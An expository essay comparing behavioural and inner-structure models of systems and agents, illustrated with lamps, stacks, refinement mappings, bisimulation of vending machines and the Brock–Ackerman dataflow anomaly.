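# Modelling agents and environments by behaviour or by inner structure

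## What is the difference between modelling behaviour and modelling inner structure?

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, such as a program, a lamp, a robot, or the world the robot moves in, that is precise enough to support proofs. A *behavioural model* specifies only which outputs follow which inputs. An *ontological model* also specifies what is inside the system: the states it passes through, its parts, the code it runs, its physical location. Software engineers have had to choose between the two since the 1970s, when they began to specify program components by their interfaces. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, face the same choice whenever they define an agent or prove a theorem about one.

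This section uses the label "ontological" for convenience. Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists, and an ontological model makes a claim about what exists inside the system. Other authors use different terms. *Agent*, a short text by the agent-foundations group Dovetail, lists the parts an agent should have (a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism for choosing actions) and presents the list as a "structural model". *Agents over Cartesian world models* contrasts a "mechanistic perspective", in which the agent maximizes an explicit utility function, with a description of the agent's behaviour. "Structural" is probably the most common term, but it can mislead because behaviour also has structure, such as a repeating pattern.

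### A lamp and three machines

A lamp with one button starts dark and is lit exactly when the number of presses so far is odd. Devices like this are standard teaching examples in the mathematics of state-based systems. nLab's *From Jacobs and Rutten A Tutorial on (Co)Algebras and (Co)Induction* describes a machine with an unknown state and a button that someone presses until a light comes on. The observer learns only how many presses that took, or that the light never came on.

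Suppose three manufacturers build the lamp. Machine A stores one bit and flips it at each press. Machine B has a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0, and it lights the lamp at 1 and 3. Machine C keeps a log of every press and lights the lamp when the log has an odd number of entries. A customer who can only press the button and look at the lamp will never find a difference.

The *interface* of a system is the set of inputs it can receive and outputs it can give, together with the rules for when each may occur. The lamp has one input, a press, which may come at any time, and two outputs, lit and dark. A *history* is the sequence of inputs and outputs exchanged so far. In a deterministic system the inputs determine the outputs, so a history can be described by its inputs alone. For the lamp, this is just the number of presses, n. A *behaviour* is a rule that gives, for every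 history, the next output or its probability. The lamp's behaviour is β(n) = lit for odd n and β(n) = dark for even n.

A *realization* is a particular machine that produces a behaviour. It has four components, (S, s₀, update, output): a set S of states, a starting state s₀, a rule that takes a state and an input to the next state, and a rule that takes a state to an output. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) uses it as a basic example of a system with inputs and outputs. The three lamps look like this:

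| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | every finite log |
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | the empty log |
| Update on a press | s becomes 1 − s | s becomes s + 1 (mod 4) | add one entry |
| Lamp lit when | s = 1 | s = 1 or s = 3 | the log has odd length |

To get from a realization to its behaviour, feed in the inputs one at a time. Write update\*(s, w) for the state that the machine reaches from s after the input sequence w. If w is empty, the machine stays at s. If w begins with the input i and continues with v, the machine moves to update(s, i) and then works through v from there. The behaviour of a machine M is then

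beh(M)(w) = output(update\*(s₀, w)).

*Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models Revisited* (2026) applies the same recursion to any state of a machine, so that each state has its own behaviour. If the machine involves chance, the behaviour gives a probability for each possible next output. The history must then include past outputs, because they carry information that the inputs don't.

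Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* when no permitted experiment through the interface can distinguish them. For deterministic machines, this means beh(M) = beh(N). After n presses, A is in state n mod 2, B is in state n mod 4 and C holds n entries, so all three have the behaviour β.

One can also prove the two machines equivalent without computing either one's behaviour. One way is to map each log of machine C to its length modulo 4, which is a state of machine B. This map takes the empty log to B's starting state, a press on both machines keeps their states matched, and matched states show the same lamp. *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) uses maps of this kind to define equivalence for Mealy machines, whose output depends on the current input as well as the state. If such a map exists, no observer can distinguish the two machines by input and output, "although their internal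 structure can be quite different".

### Agents and environments have the same form

These definitions apply to more than lamps. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from an interface of two finite sets, actions and observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions. An environment is a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. When a human plays chess against a program, each is part of the other's environment.

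An agent's behaviour is its *policy*, the rule that maps histories to actions. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Under its definition, two machines with the same policy are the same agent, even if their inner workings differ.

The symmetry also holds for realizations. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a paper on when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, gives both the policy and the environment an internal state, an update rule and an output rule. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, the environment updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The policy receives only the observations, but this set-up needs explicit environment states because the performance measure is a function of them.

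Real agents can use only what they have stored of their history. The textbook section *2.1 Agents and Environments* therefore distinguishes a "transduction", a function from histories to commands, from a "controller", which implements it with limited memory. The section gives the example of an agent that orders toilet paper for a household. The agent buys four dozen rolls if the household has fewer than five dozen and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it buys one dozen if fewer than a dozen are left, and nothing if there are more. A controller that stores the last 20 prices can implement this rule. A simpler controller stores only a running estimate of the average and adjusts it with each new price.

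Unlike A and B, the two controllers are not behaviourally equivalent. The running estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so for some price histories one controller orders four dozen rolls and the other does not. A household could reasonably ignore this difference, but a theorem about the exact behaviour of the 20-price controller does not carry over to the one that uses a running estimate.

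### The invariance test

Some questions about the lamp have the same answer for all three machines, and some do not.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp lit after seven presses? | yes | yes | yes |
| How many states does the smallest equivalent machine have? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| How much memory does the device use? | one bit | two bits | more with every press |
| Does the device record that someone pressed the button twice? | no | in part | yes |

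In the last row, machine A is back in its factory state after two presses, so inspecting the bit won't reveal that anyone touched the machine. Machine B's counter is at 2, so we can tell two presses from none, but not from six. Machine C's log contains both presses.

The *invariance test* distinguishes the upper and lower rows. A property can be defined on the interface alone if and only if it has the same value for all behaviourally equivalent systems.

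This is nearly trivial mathematically. Behavioural equivalence sorts realizations into classes, one for each behaviour. If a property P depends only on a machine's behaviour, then machines in the same class must agree on P. Conversely, if all machines in each class agree on P, we can define Q(β) as the value of P for any machine with behaviour β. The choice of machine doesn't matter, and at least one always exists, because a machine built like C, with the history itself as its state and β as its output rule, realizes any behaviour β. Q is then the definition of P on the interface. To show that a property fails the test, it is enough to find two machines that behave the same but differ in that property. A and B are such a pair for memory use.

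The smallest possible number of states also passes the test, though this is less obvious because it seems to describe inner structure. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) contains the theorem that every input-output function whose outputs depend only on inputs received so far has a unique minimal Mealy machine, and that two states of a machine can merge exactly when they respond alike to all future inputs. In the lamp example, states 0 and 2 of machine B respond alike to all future inputs, as do states 1 and 3, and merging each pair gives machine A.

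*A Complete Theory of Sequential Digital Circuits* (2022) builds the minimal machine without starting from another machine, by using behaviours themselves as states. If the machine starts in β, the behaviour that remains after one press is the reverse of β, lit after an even number of further presses. A second press returns it to β, so the machine has two states and needs one bit of memory. The interface therefore determines how much memory a task requires, but not how much a particular device uses.

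### Functions and algorithms

Programmers know the same contrast as the difference between a function and an algorithm. *Behavior versus structure*, another text from Dovetail, defines a function as a set of ordered pairs, each an input with its output. Two functions are equal if they contain the same pairs, however those pairs are produced. Thus x + x and 2x are the same function, and so are quicksort and bubblesort, considered as functions from unsorted lists to sorted ones. Quicksort picks an element, splits the list into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each part in the same way. Bubblesort instead goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

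Every computable function can be computed by infinitely many algorithms, each with its own length and running time. The function has such properties only through the whole set of algorithms that compute it. For example, it may have a minimum running time, but it has no maximum, because anyone can add idle steps to a program.

*Behavior versus structure* also gives a reason to care about inner structure. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not generalize to others, whereas agent-like structure does, and the structure of a built system determines everything it could do. This is right as a point about evidence. A fourth lamp might work like the others for a million presses and then stay dark permanently. It would pass any test a customer had the patience to run, but inspecting its wiring would quickly reveal the difference.

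But the fourth lamp is not behaviourally equivalent to A, B and C, because a behaviour covers every history, including those that nobody will ever try. If the danger lies in the output, the question "Can this system ever produce a dangerous output?" therefore passes the invariance test, and we can define the danger without describing inner structure. Inspecting that structure may still be the only practical way to answer the question.

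### What the definition is for, and which experiments count

The test is simple but hard to apply, partly because one word often covers several properties, and we can choose between them only by considering what the definition is for. An engineer choosing a chip for the lamp and a tenant who suspects that the bedroom lamp keeps a record of the night will both ask about "memory". The engineer's question passes the test because it is about how much memory the task requires, whereas the tenant's fails because it is about how much this lamp has stored.

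In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian want to judge an agent by "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". They distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from sequences of percepts to actions, from the agent program that implements it on a given machine. A program's value in an environment is the utility of the sequence of environment states that its agent function brings about, so two programs with the same agent function have the same value. If the designer cared about something else, such as the electricity the program consumes, this value would not reflect it unless the environment's states included the electricity meter.

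The other difficulty is that equivalence depends on which experiments are permitted. Someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell quicksort from bubblesort, but someone who can also time the programs can. The mathematics of sorting treats speed as a property of the algorithm, whereas Russell and Subramanian treat it as part of the behaviour. Their agent function gives an action for every time step, possibly a null action while the program is still computing, so a slower program generally implements a different function. A chess program that searches the game to the end would choose the best move in each position, but it would run out of time and so fall short of the optimal agent function.

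A richer interface can split classes of equivalent systems but never merge them. At one extreme, *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* points out that systems with no inputs or outputs all look the same from outside. Adding a display that shows the internal counter lets an observer tell machines A and B apart at the second press. If every reading of every component counts as an output, then every property of the realization counts as behavioural, and the behavioural model contains everything the ontological model did.

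When a system involves chance, people who agree on its interface can still disagree about what counts as the same behaviour. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* examines the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input, and in what sense the brain's model must then match the environment. It considers three definitions of behavioural equivalence. It rejects one, which requires the transition probabilities between groups of hidden states to agree, as too strict, because a model can predict well without reproducing the hidden workings of the world.

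## How does software specify a component by its interface?

The designers of a software component decide which operations other programs can perform on it. A module that stores text can offer a function that returns any requested character, or it can publish its memory layout and let other programs read the characters directly, which makes those programs depend on the layout. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) made this choice the basis for dividing a large program into parts.

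His example is a program that produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index. The program takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "stacks hold plates" therefore appears three times, under "hold", "plates" and "stacks".

A conventional design follows the flowchart, with one module to read the lines, another to form the shifts, another to sort them and another to print them. The modules share tables in memory, and the input module packs four characters into each machine word. Switching to one character per machine word means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, a line-storage module provides functions such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The other modules call these functions instead of accessing the tables directly, so a change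 in packing affects only the line-storage module.

Parnas called the principle "information hiding", meaning that each module hides one design decision from all the others. His alphabetizer, for example, may sort everything in advance or find each entry on request, and the other modules need no change either way. Information hiding restricts what the programmers of one module may assume about another, and it may leave no trace in the running program. Parnas's two designs for the whole program could assemble into exactly the same machine code.

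An interface can also reveal too much without mentioning memory. Parnas's specification of his module for circular shifts described only its behaviour, but it required the module to return the shifts in a fixed order, with all the shifts of one line before those of the next. He later called this a design error. The other modules needed only a guarantee that each shift appeared exactly once and a way to find the line it came from. Fixing the order ruled out a module that produces the shifts in alphabetical order and so leaves the alphabetizer with nothing to do.

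### The stack axioms

Liskov and Zilles applied the same idea to data in *Programming with abstract data types* (1974). An abstract data type consists of a set of objects and a set of operations. Liskov later summarized the proposal in *The Power Of Abstraction*, writing that the operations provide the only way to use the objects. For example, Liskov notes in *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy* (1987) that programs manipulate integers through operations such as addition, whether or not the machine represents them in two's complement.

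The standard textbook example is the stack, a store from which the last item in is the first item out. Its operations are empty, which creates a stack, push(s, x), which adds the item x, pop(s), which removes the newest item, top(s), which returns the newest item, and isEmpty(s). Two axioms do most of the work:

top(push(s, x)) = x

pop(push(s, x)) = s

The two axioms don't refer to memory, but a programmer can use them to work out what any sequence of operations returns. For example, top(pop(push(push(empty, 3), 5))) simplifies to top(push(empty, 3)), which is 3.

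Many real stacks consist of an array a and a pointer p to the first free cell. Push writes x into a[p] and adds 1 to p. Pop subtracts 1 from p, and top reads a[p − 1].

| Step | Cells of the array | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Push 7 | 7, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| Pop | 7, 0, 0, … | 0 |

The last row differs from the first because the 7 is still in the array. So pop(push(s, x)) = s is false for this stack if "=" compares states of memory. But no sequence of stack operations can reveal the leftover 7. The top operation reads only below the pointer, and only a push can move the pointer past that cell again, which overwrites the 7. The axiom therefore holds up to observation, that is, if "=" means that no sequence of operations gives different results from the two states.

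Programmers almost always want this weaker reading, but it does not require popped values to be erased. If the 7 were a password, someone with access to the raw memory could still recover it, and the axioms would not prevent this. "Erases whatever it pops" fails the invariance test, as does the lamp's log of button presses.

### Representation independence

The argument about the leftover 7 compared two states of one implementation. John Reynolds, in work that began in 1974, and John Mitchell, in 1986, developed a general method for comparing two implementations. The method is to find a relation R between the states of one and the states of the other. Suppose every operation preserves R, and operations that return ordinary values return equal values on related states. Then every *client*, meaning a program that uses the data type only through its operations, computes the same result with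 either implementation. This property is called *representation independence*.

Suppose the array stack has an array that never runs out of cells, and a second stack stores its items in a list ⟨x₀, …, xₙ₋₁⟩ with the newest item last. Let R relate this list to the array state (a, p) when p = n and a[i] = xᵢ for every i below n. We then need to check each operation against R.

- **Empty.** The empty list has n = 0 and the new array has p = 0. There are no items to compare, so R holds.
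- **Push x.** The list gains x at position n. The array gains x in cell p, which is cell n, and the pointer moves to n + 1. The earlier cells stay as they were, so R still holds.
- **Pop.** The list loses its last item and the pointer drops to n − 1. The remaining n − 1 items still agree. If the stack is already empty, let both implementations do nothing.
- **Top and isEmpty.** The list returns xₙ₋₁ and the array returns a[p − 1], which R makes equal. One stack is empty when n = 0 and the other when p = 0, and R makes n and p equal. If there is no top item, let both return the same error.

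We can run any client twice, once with each implementation, and compare the runs step by step. At every step, the client's ordinary variables hold equal values in the two runs, and its stack variables hold related states. Ordinary calculations on equal values give equal results. Branches depend on ordinary values, so both runs take the same branch. Stack operations keep related states related, by the checks above. By induction on the number of steps, the two runs print the same output. Reynolds and Mitchell covered richer languages, where clients can also pass functions to one another, but the principle is the same.

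The relation puts no condition on the cells from p upward, where popped items remain, so it relates the empty list both to the fresh array and to the array with the leftover 7. Any client therefore gets the same results from either array state as from the empty list, which proves the second stack axiom up to observation. The proof would fail for an array with only 100 cells, because the two stacks would stop being related at the 101st push and a client could detect the difference. The designer would then have to make the limit part of the interface.

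The lamp example used a map from one machine's states to the other's. A relation can also work where such a map fails. Suppose the list stack also keeps a hidden count of all the pushes it has received. The array does not determine the count, since pushing and popping 7 once leaves the same array as doing it twice. The list and count do not determine which popped values remain in the array either. So no map works in either direction, but the relation R still works when extended to ignore the count.

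### Machines as maps, and the final machine

The stack proof is one case of a general theory of state-based systems. In Rutten (2000), in *Universal coalgebra*, a machine with inputs A and outputs B is a set of states S with a single map

c : S → B × S^A,

where S^A is the set of functions from A to S. The map sends a state to its current output together with a table of the next state for each input. This is the Moore machine of the lamps with the output and update rules packed together and no starting state chosen. Rutten calls such a map a *coalgebra*. Jacobs, in *Introduction to Coalgebra*, notes that the right-hand side of the arrow often goes by the name "type or interface". For a stack, A contains pop and every push x, while B contains every item and the signal "empty".

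A homomorphism between two machines is a map of states that preserves outputs and transitions. A machine is *final* if every machine of the same type has exactly one homomorphism into it. For the type above, Rutten identifies the final machine as the set of all functions from finite input strings to outputs. Its states are the behaviours, as in the minimal machine for the lamp. In state φ, the machine outputs φ(ε), where ε is the empty string. On input a, it moves to the behaviour whose value on any string v is φ(av).

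There is only one homomorphism f from a given machine into this one. Since f preserves outputs, f(s)(ε) must equal the output of s for each state s. Since f preserves transitions, f(s)(av) must equal f(s′)(v), where s′ is the state that s reaches on input a. These equations determine f(s) on every input word by the same recursion that gave each lamp its behaviour, so f(s) is the behaviour of the given machine when it starts in s.

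Rutten proves that f sends two states to the same behaviour exactly when some *bisimulation* relates them. For machines of this type, a bisimulation is a relation like R, in which related states have equal outputs and each input takes them to related states. So if two deterministic implementations behave the same, the relation that the stack method needs exists, although a person still has to find it.

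In the final machine, pop(push(s, x)) = s is literally true. The fresh array and the array with the leftover 7 have the same behaviour, so f maps both to the same element. The final machine also contains behaviours that no stack has, such as one that always shows 7, whatever the client pushes. The interface determines the set of possible behaviours, and the axioms select the stacks among them.

The number of states in the final machine depends on what an observer can see. *Coalgebra, lecture 1, second part* (Rot, 2018) describes a machine with a button and no display. Its final machine has a single state because an observer has no output to compare. If the machine can break, the final machine has one state for each possible number of presses before the break and one for never breaking.

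Some types of machine have no final machine. Rutten's example is a nondeterministic system in which a state may have any set of successors. A final machine of this type would need exactly one state for every set of its own states, which is impossible because a set always has more subsets than members. If each state has only finitely many successors, a final machine does exist.

### Construction and observation

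Jacobs and Rutten (2011), in *An introduction to (co)algebra and (co)induction*, compare coalgebra with the older subject of algebra, the study of sets with operations, such as groups and vector spaces. An algebra's map runs in the opposite direction to a coalgebra's, from ingredients into the set. For stacks, the ingredients are either nothing, which gives the empty stack, or an item and an existing stack, which give a larger one. According to nLab's notes on an earlier tutorial by Jacobs and Rutten, repeated use of these constructors, empty and push, generates the *initial* algebra. Its members are terms such as push(push(empty, 3), 5).

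Every member of the initial algebra has a finite construction, so a proof by induction can start from the empty stack and cover each push. The final machine also contains a stack that shows 7 and still shows 7 after any number of pops. No finite series of pushes builds this stack, but a machine could behave like it with only one extra bit of information, a mark meaning "all sevens from here down". Proofs about this stack have to compare observations, because there is no first construction step where induction could start.

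In Rutten's comparison of the two theories, an initial algebra has no proper subalgebras, so it contains only what the constructors built, while a final machine has no proper quotients, so no two of its states could merge without losing an observable difference. Constructors suit finite data such as lists and trees. Observation better suits machines that keep running, which is why Vladimir Nesov could later apply it to agents and their environments.

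### Why specifications still describe a state

If a client can depend only on a component's behaviour, a specification could in principle just give the output for every input string. This is awkward even for a stack. The output after a history is the item from the latest push that no later pop has cancelled, and the rule must also cover pops on an empty stack. It is much easier to write "the state is a list; push adds an item at the end; pop removes the last item if there is one; top returns the last item".

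VDM, a method that grew out of work at IBM's Vienna laboratory, and Z, a notation from Oxford, both specify a component by giving it an explicit state and describing each operation by its effect on that state. The reader has to treat the state as hidden. If the specification describes the state as a list, an implementer can still use an array as long as the operations return the right results, and a client may not assume that the program contains a list.

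Cliff Jones, one of the developers of VDM, proposed a test for whether such a state contains more than it should. A specification has *implementation bias* if it has two different states that no sequence of operations can tell apart. The list specification of a stack is free of bias, because lists of different lengths run out after different numbers of pops, and different lists of the same length show different top items at some point as they are popped. A specification with an array and a pointer as its state would be biased, because popped items can stay in the array without affecting the result of any later operation. Among the lamps, the counter of machine B is biased and the single bit of machine A is not. In Rutten's terms, a specification is free of bias when the homomorphism into the final machine sends different states to different behaviours.

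Bias can make a correct implementation harder to verify, though it does not change which implementations are correct. The usual proof in VDM maps each state of the implementation to the specification state it represents. Suppose the specification of the lamp counts every press and the manufacturer builds machine A, which stores one bit. The lamp is correct, but nobody can compute the number of presses from one bit, so the map does not exist. For deterministic machines, removing the bias solves the problem, because each reachable state of a correct implementation then behaves like exactly one reachable state of the specification. When the specification leaves some choices open, a suitable map may not exist even without bias.

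### Refinement mappings

Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988, with a journal version in 1991), examined when such a proof is possible. In their framework, every state has a visible part and an internal part, and a system produces an infinite sequence of states, here called a run. A specification permits a visible run if internal states can be added to make it a run of the specification's state machine. For a queue, the internal state might be the sequence of items waiting in it. These internal states serve only to describe which visible runs the specification permits.

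An implementation is correct if the specification permits every visible run the implementation can produce. Proving this directly requires finding internal states of the specification to match each whole run, which may be infinitely long. With a *refinement mapping*, a function from implementation states to specification states, the proof can check single steps instead. The mapping leaves the visible part of the state unchanged and turns each step of the implementation into a step of the specification or into no change. If the implementation keeps the queue in an array, the mapping reads the waiting items out of the array.

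Abadi and Lamport give three reasons why a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping.

The specification may store more about the past than the implementation does. Their example is a clock specified by an unbounded number, of which the system displays only the last binary digit. An implementation can just alternate between 0 and 1, so its state does not determine the full number. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives a similar pair of specifications, one storing all the numbers entered so far and the other only the largest. Every visible run of the second is also a visible run of the first, but the largest number does not determine the others.

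The specification may make a choice earlier than necessary. Suppose a system displays ten arbitrary values in sequence. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the implementation chooses each one only when displaying it. Observers see the same possible sequences from both. But a mapping cannot obtain all ten values from the implementation's internal state at the start, because the implementation has not chosen most of them yet.

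The specification may also take more internal steps than the implementation. For example, both may describe a clock that displays hours and minutes and keeps the seconds internal. If the specification advances by one second per step and the implementation by ten, the specification needs 60 steps to reach each new minute and the implementation needs only six. A mapping that matches each implementation step to at most one specification step therefore cannot work.

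The remedy is to add *auxiliary variables* to the description of the implementation. A *history variable* records past events, such as the number of ticks so far, which supplies the missing clock value. A *prophecy variable* predicts future events. In the example of the ten values, it holds a guess at the remaining values, and the augmented description allows only runs in which the guess is right. The mapping then combines the values already displayed with the predicted ones. On the web page for *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls introducing prophecy variables after Jim Saxe found an example that history variables, already in common use, could not handle.

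Abadi and Lamport prove that these additions suffice under three conditions. First, a *liveness* requirement, which says that something must eventually happen, must not rule out any finite course of events that the implementation's state machine allows. Second, the specification must allow only finitely many choices for its internal states over any finite part of a visible run. Third, if the specification forbids a complete run, the visible part of the run and a finite portion of the whole must be enough to show this. With properly written specifications, the method always works for *safety* requirements, which say that something bad never happens. The 1988 paper leaves open how far the method extends to arbitrary liveness requirements.

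An implementation does not have to contain the auxiliary variables. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding them that guarantee the description keeps its meaning, "the set of behaviors that it describes". A manufacturer who proves machine A correct with a history variable that counts presses does not have to put a counter in the lamp. The count is inner structure in the proof, but the specification does not imply that the lamp contains it.

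### What a component gives up by using only the interface

The separation has drawbacks when components have to work together. *On Understanding Data Abstraction, Revisited* (Cook, 2009) shows this with sets of integers, which a programmer can hide behind an interface in two ways.

An abstract data type for sets hides its representation, such as a list, from clients, but all of the type's operations can read it. If the lists are unsorted, the union operation inserts the members of one set into the other, searching for a duplicate each time. For two sets of 1,000 integers with no common members, this takes about 1.5 million comparisons. If the lists are sorted, the operation can walk through both at once and merge them with a few thousand comparisons. It can do this because it can read both representations and the type system guarantees that both are sorted lists. Because of the same guarantee,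 a program that uses unsorted lists in one part and sorted lists in another cannot pass one of each to a single union operation.

A set represented as an object is a collection of functions, and in the simplest version the only function is its membership test. The empty set is the function that returns false for every integer. Inserting n into s gives a function that returns true for i if i = n or s(i) is true, and the union of s and t returns true for i if s(i) or t(i) is true. Union accepts any membership test, so it can combine the even integers, the interval from 2 to 5 and a set built by insertion. A programmer can later add the set of prime numbers without changing the existing code.

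This freedom requires that an object access other objects only through their public interfaces, not their representations. Cook calls this restriction "autognosis", or self-knowledge. Forming the union of two sorted lists is then quick, because the new object just refers to the old ones, but each membership test may have to search both lists. The fast merge for sorted lists is impossible unless the interface is extended. According to Cook, an abstract data type can become an object interface with no loss of function as long as none of its operations inspects several representations at once.

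Under strict autognosis, the interval from 2 to 5 and the set made by inserting 2, 3, 4 and 5 should be interchangeable everywhere, and a bisimulation between them would prove it. But many object-oriented languages let a program check whether two references point to the same object, or which class an object belongs to. Either check can distinguish the two sets, and a program that relies on the result may break when someone substitutes one set for the other.

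The form S → B × S^A is too simple for sets with a union method. Union takes another set as its input, so the inputs include the kind of object the machine is supposed to define. Cook identifies this as the obstacle to treating his set objects directly as elements of a final coalgebra.

Object interfaces also make verification harder. A client of an abstract data type depends on one implementation, and outside code cannot tamper with its representation, so a proof that the implementation is correct stays valid. An object interface accepts any object whose functions have the right types. In Cook's example of a bad set, the test for emptiness returns a random result and the test for membership depends on the time of day, yet the type checker accepts it. Excluding such a set would require a behavioural specification and a proof that each new object satisfies it.

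A wider interface can restore some of the lost operations. With membership tests alone, a program can't establish that two arbitrary sets have no common member, because it would have to test every integer. Cook's interface therefore can't include intersection, since it requires every set to have a method that checks whether the set is empty. A method that lists a set's members would solve the problem for finite sets, but a program that used it to compare the even integers with the odd ones would never finish. The fast merge needs the members listed in ascending order, which is impossible for the even integers because they have no smallest member.

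## When are two systems behaving the same?

Two vending machines each sell tea and coffee for one euro. The *open* machine accepts the coin and then responds to either button. The *committed* machine selects a drink when the coin drops, without showing which, and then responds only to that drink's button. In the notation of process theory, a dot means "and then" and a plus sign means that either alternative may happen. The open machine is coin.(tea + coffee) and the committed machine is coin.tea + coin.coffee. Robin Milner, who founded one of the main theories of communicating processes, made such comparisons a standard example.

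A *trace* is a finite sequence of actions that a system can perform from its starting state. Two systems are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces. Both machines have four: the empty sequence, a coin, a coin followed by tea, and a coin followed by coffee. Now suppose the user wants only coffee, as Tribastone does for a similar pair in *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation*. The open machine always serves this user, but the committed machine may be able to serve only tea, in which case the user has paid and gets nothing. "A paying customer can always get coffee" therefore fails the invariance test if "same behaviour" means trace equivalence.

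For systems that react to their users, the lecture notes *Equivalences of concurrent programs* recommend bisimulation, which the comparison of the two stacks used in its deterministic form. In general, a relation B between states is a *bisimulation* if it meets two conditions whenever it relates q to r:

- if an action can take q to q′, the same action can take r to some r′ that B relates to q′;
- if an action can take r to r′, the same action can take q to some q′ that B relates to r′.

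Two systems are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates their starting states. The two vending machines are not bisimilar. The committed machine can take a coin and move to a state that offers only tea. The open machine can match this only by moving to the state that offers both drinks. A bisimulation would then have to relate these two states, but it can't, because only one of them offers coffee.

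### Watching, blocking and copying

Each notion of equivalence corresponds to a set of experiments that an observer is permitted to run. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) describes these experiments using a black box whose display shows the action in progress. In the simplest version, the last action stays on the display when the system stops, so the observer can't distinguish a stopped system from a busy one and learns only the traces.

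If the display goes blank when the system stops, the observer can also distinguish a machine that always offers tea after a coin from one that sometimes takes the coin and stops. This still doesn't separate the open machine from the committed one, since each stops only after serving a drink. Van Glabbeek therefore adds a switch for each action so that the observer can block it. With tea blocked and coffee free, the committed machine may go blank after the coin, but the open machine never does. The observer records the blank display as a *failure pair*, which consists of the sequence "coin" and the refused set {coffee}.

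Bisimulation makes still finer distinctions. Suppose both machines have a single "brew" button in place of the two drink buttons, and the machine selects the drink. The first machine selects it when the customer presses brew: coin.(brew.tea + brew.coffee). The second selects it when the customer inserts the coin: coin.brew.tea + coin.brew.coffee. Blocking actions reveals no difference, because after the coin both machines accept only brew, and after brew each offers one drink, which may be tea or coffee. Yet they are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first machine can still produce either drink, while the second can produce only the one it has already selected.

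An observer could detect this by saving the machine's state after the coin, making several copies, and pressing brew on each. If the drink is already settled, all the copies produce the same one. Nobody can do this with a physical vending machine, but it is routine with a program.

Van Glabbeek compares eleven equivalences for systems that perform one action at a time and have finitely many ways to proceed from each state. Trace equivalence is the coarsest, treating the most systems as the same, and bisimulation is the finest. The others lie between them, but some can't be ranked against each other because each makes distinctions that the other misses. A fuller version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, covers fifteen. Van Glabbeek holds that the right equivalence depends on the system's surroundings and on what its user cares about, and so does not single one out as correct.

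All the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic machines, which here means machines where no state has two different successors for the same action. States that behave the same are then always bisimilar, as with Rutten's machines. Suppose q and r have the same traces and action a takes q to q′. Then a also takes r to some r′, and the same sequences can follow in both cases, so q′ and r′ have the same traces. This is why the lamps and the stacks needed only one notion of equivalence.

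### The Brock–Ackerman anomaly

A dataflow network consists of processes joined by channels. Each channel is a queue that can hold any number of values and never loses or reorders them. A process is *determinate* if the values it receives determine the values it sends, regardless of when they arrive. In 1974 Gilles Kahn showed how to calculate the output of a network of determinate processes by describing each process as a function from input sequences to output sequences.

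*A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation* (Brock, 1983) illustrates the method with a network that computes running sums. An adder combines the input with a second stream, which is a 0 followed by the network's own output. For the input 1 2 3, the calculation starts with an empty output. The second stream is then just 0, so the adder produces 1. This makes the second stream 0 1, which gives the output 1 3, and the next round gives 1 3 6. Another round changes nothing, so the output is 1 3 6.

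Some useful systems can't be determinate. Brock imagines a printer shared by two users, Alice and Zane. If timing must not affect the result, the designer has to fix in advance whose request comes first, and Zane might wait forever for Alice to print something. A *merge* solves this by passing on values from two channels roughly in order of arrival. Given 5 6 on one channel and 7 on the other, it may send 5 6 7, 5 7 6 or 7 5 6. The obvious way to extend Kahn's model is to replace each function with an *input-output relation*, which lists all possible output sequences for each input.

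Brock and Bill Ackerman showed in 1981 that this relation leaves out something essential. They built two networks, each with a left and a right input channel. A duplicator on each channel sends two copies of the first value it receives and nothing more. A merge combines the copies into one stream, and a last process passes on the first two values of that stream. In the *unbuffered* network, the last process sends each value as soon as it arrives. In the *buffered* network, it waits for two values and then sends both.

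| Left input begins with | Right input begins with | Possible outputs of either network |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing |
| x | nothing | x x |
| nothing | y | y y |
| x | y | x x, x y, y x, y y |

The two input-output relations are equal. The duplicators give the last process at least two values whenever there is any input, so the buffer never holds a value back permanently.

Now suppose a process multiplies each output value by five and sends the result to the right input, and the left input receives a single 1. In the unbuffered network, the left duplicator sends 1 1, the merge passes on the first 1, and the network outputs it immediately. The loop turns it into a 5, which the right duplicator copies. The merge may now have both a 1 and a 5 waiting, and it can pass on either. The final output is 1 1 or 1 5.

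In the buffered network, the merge also passes on the first 1, but the last process holds it. Nothing has gone round the loop yet, so the next value to reach the merge can only be the second 1. The network then outputs 1 1. Copies of 5 come back to the merge too late to affect the output.

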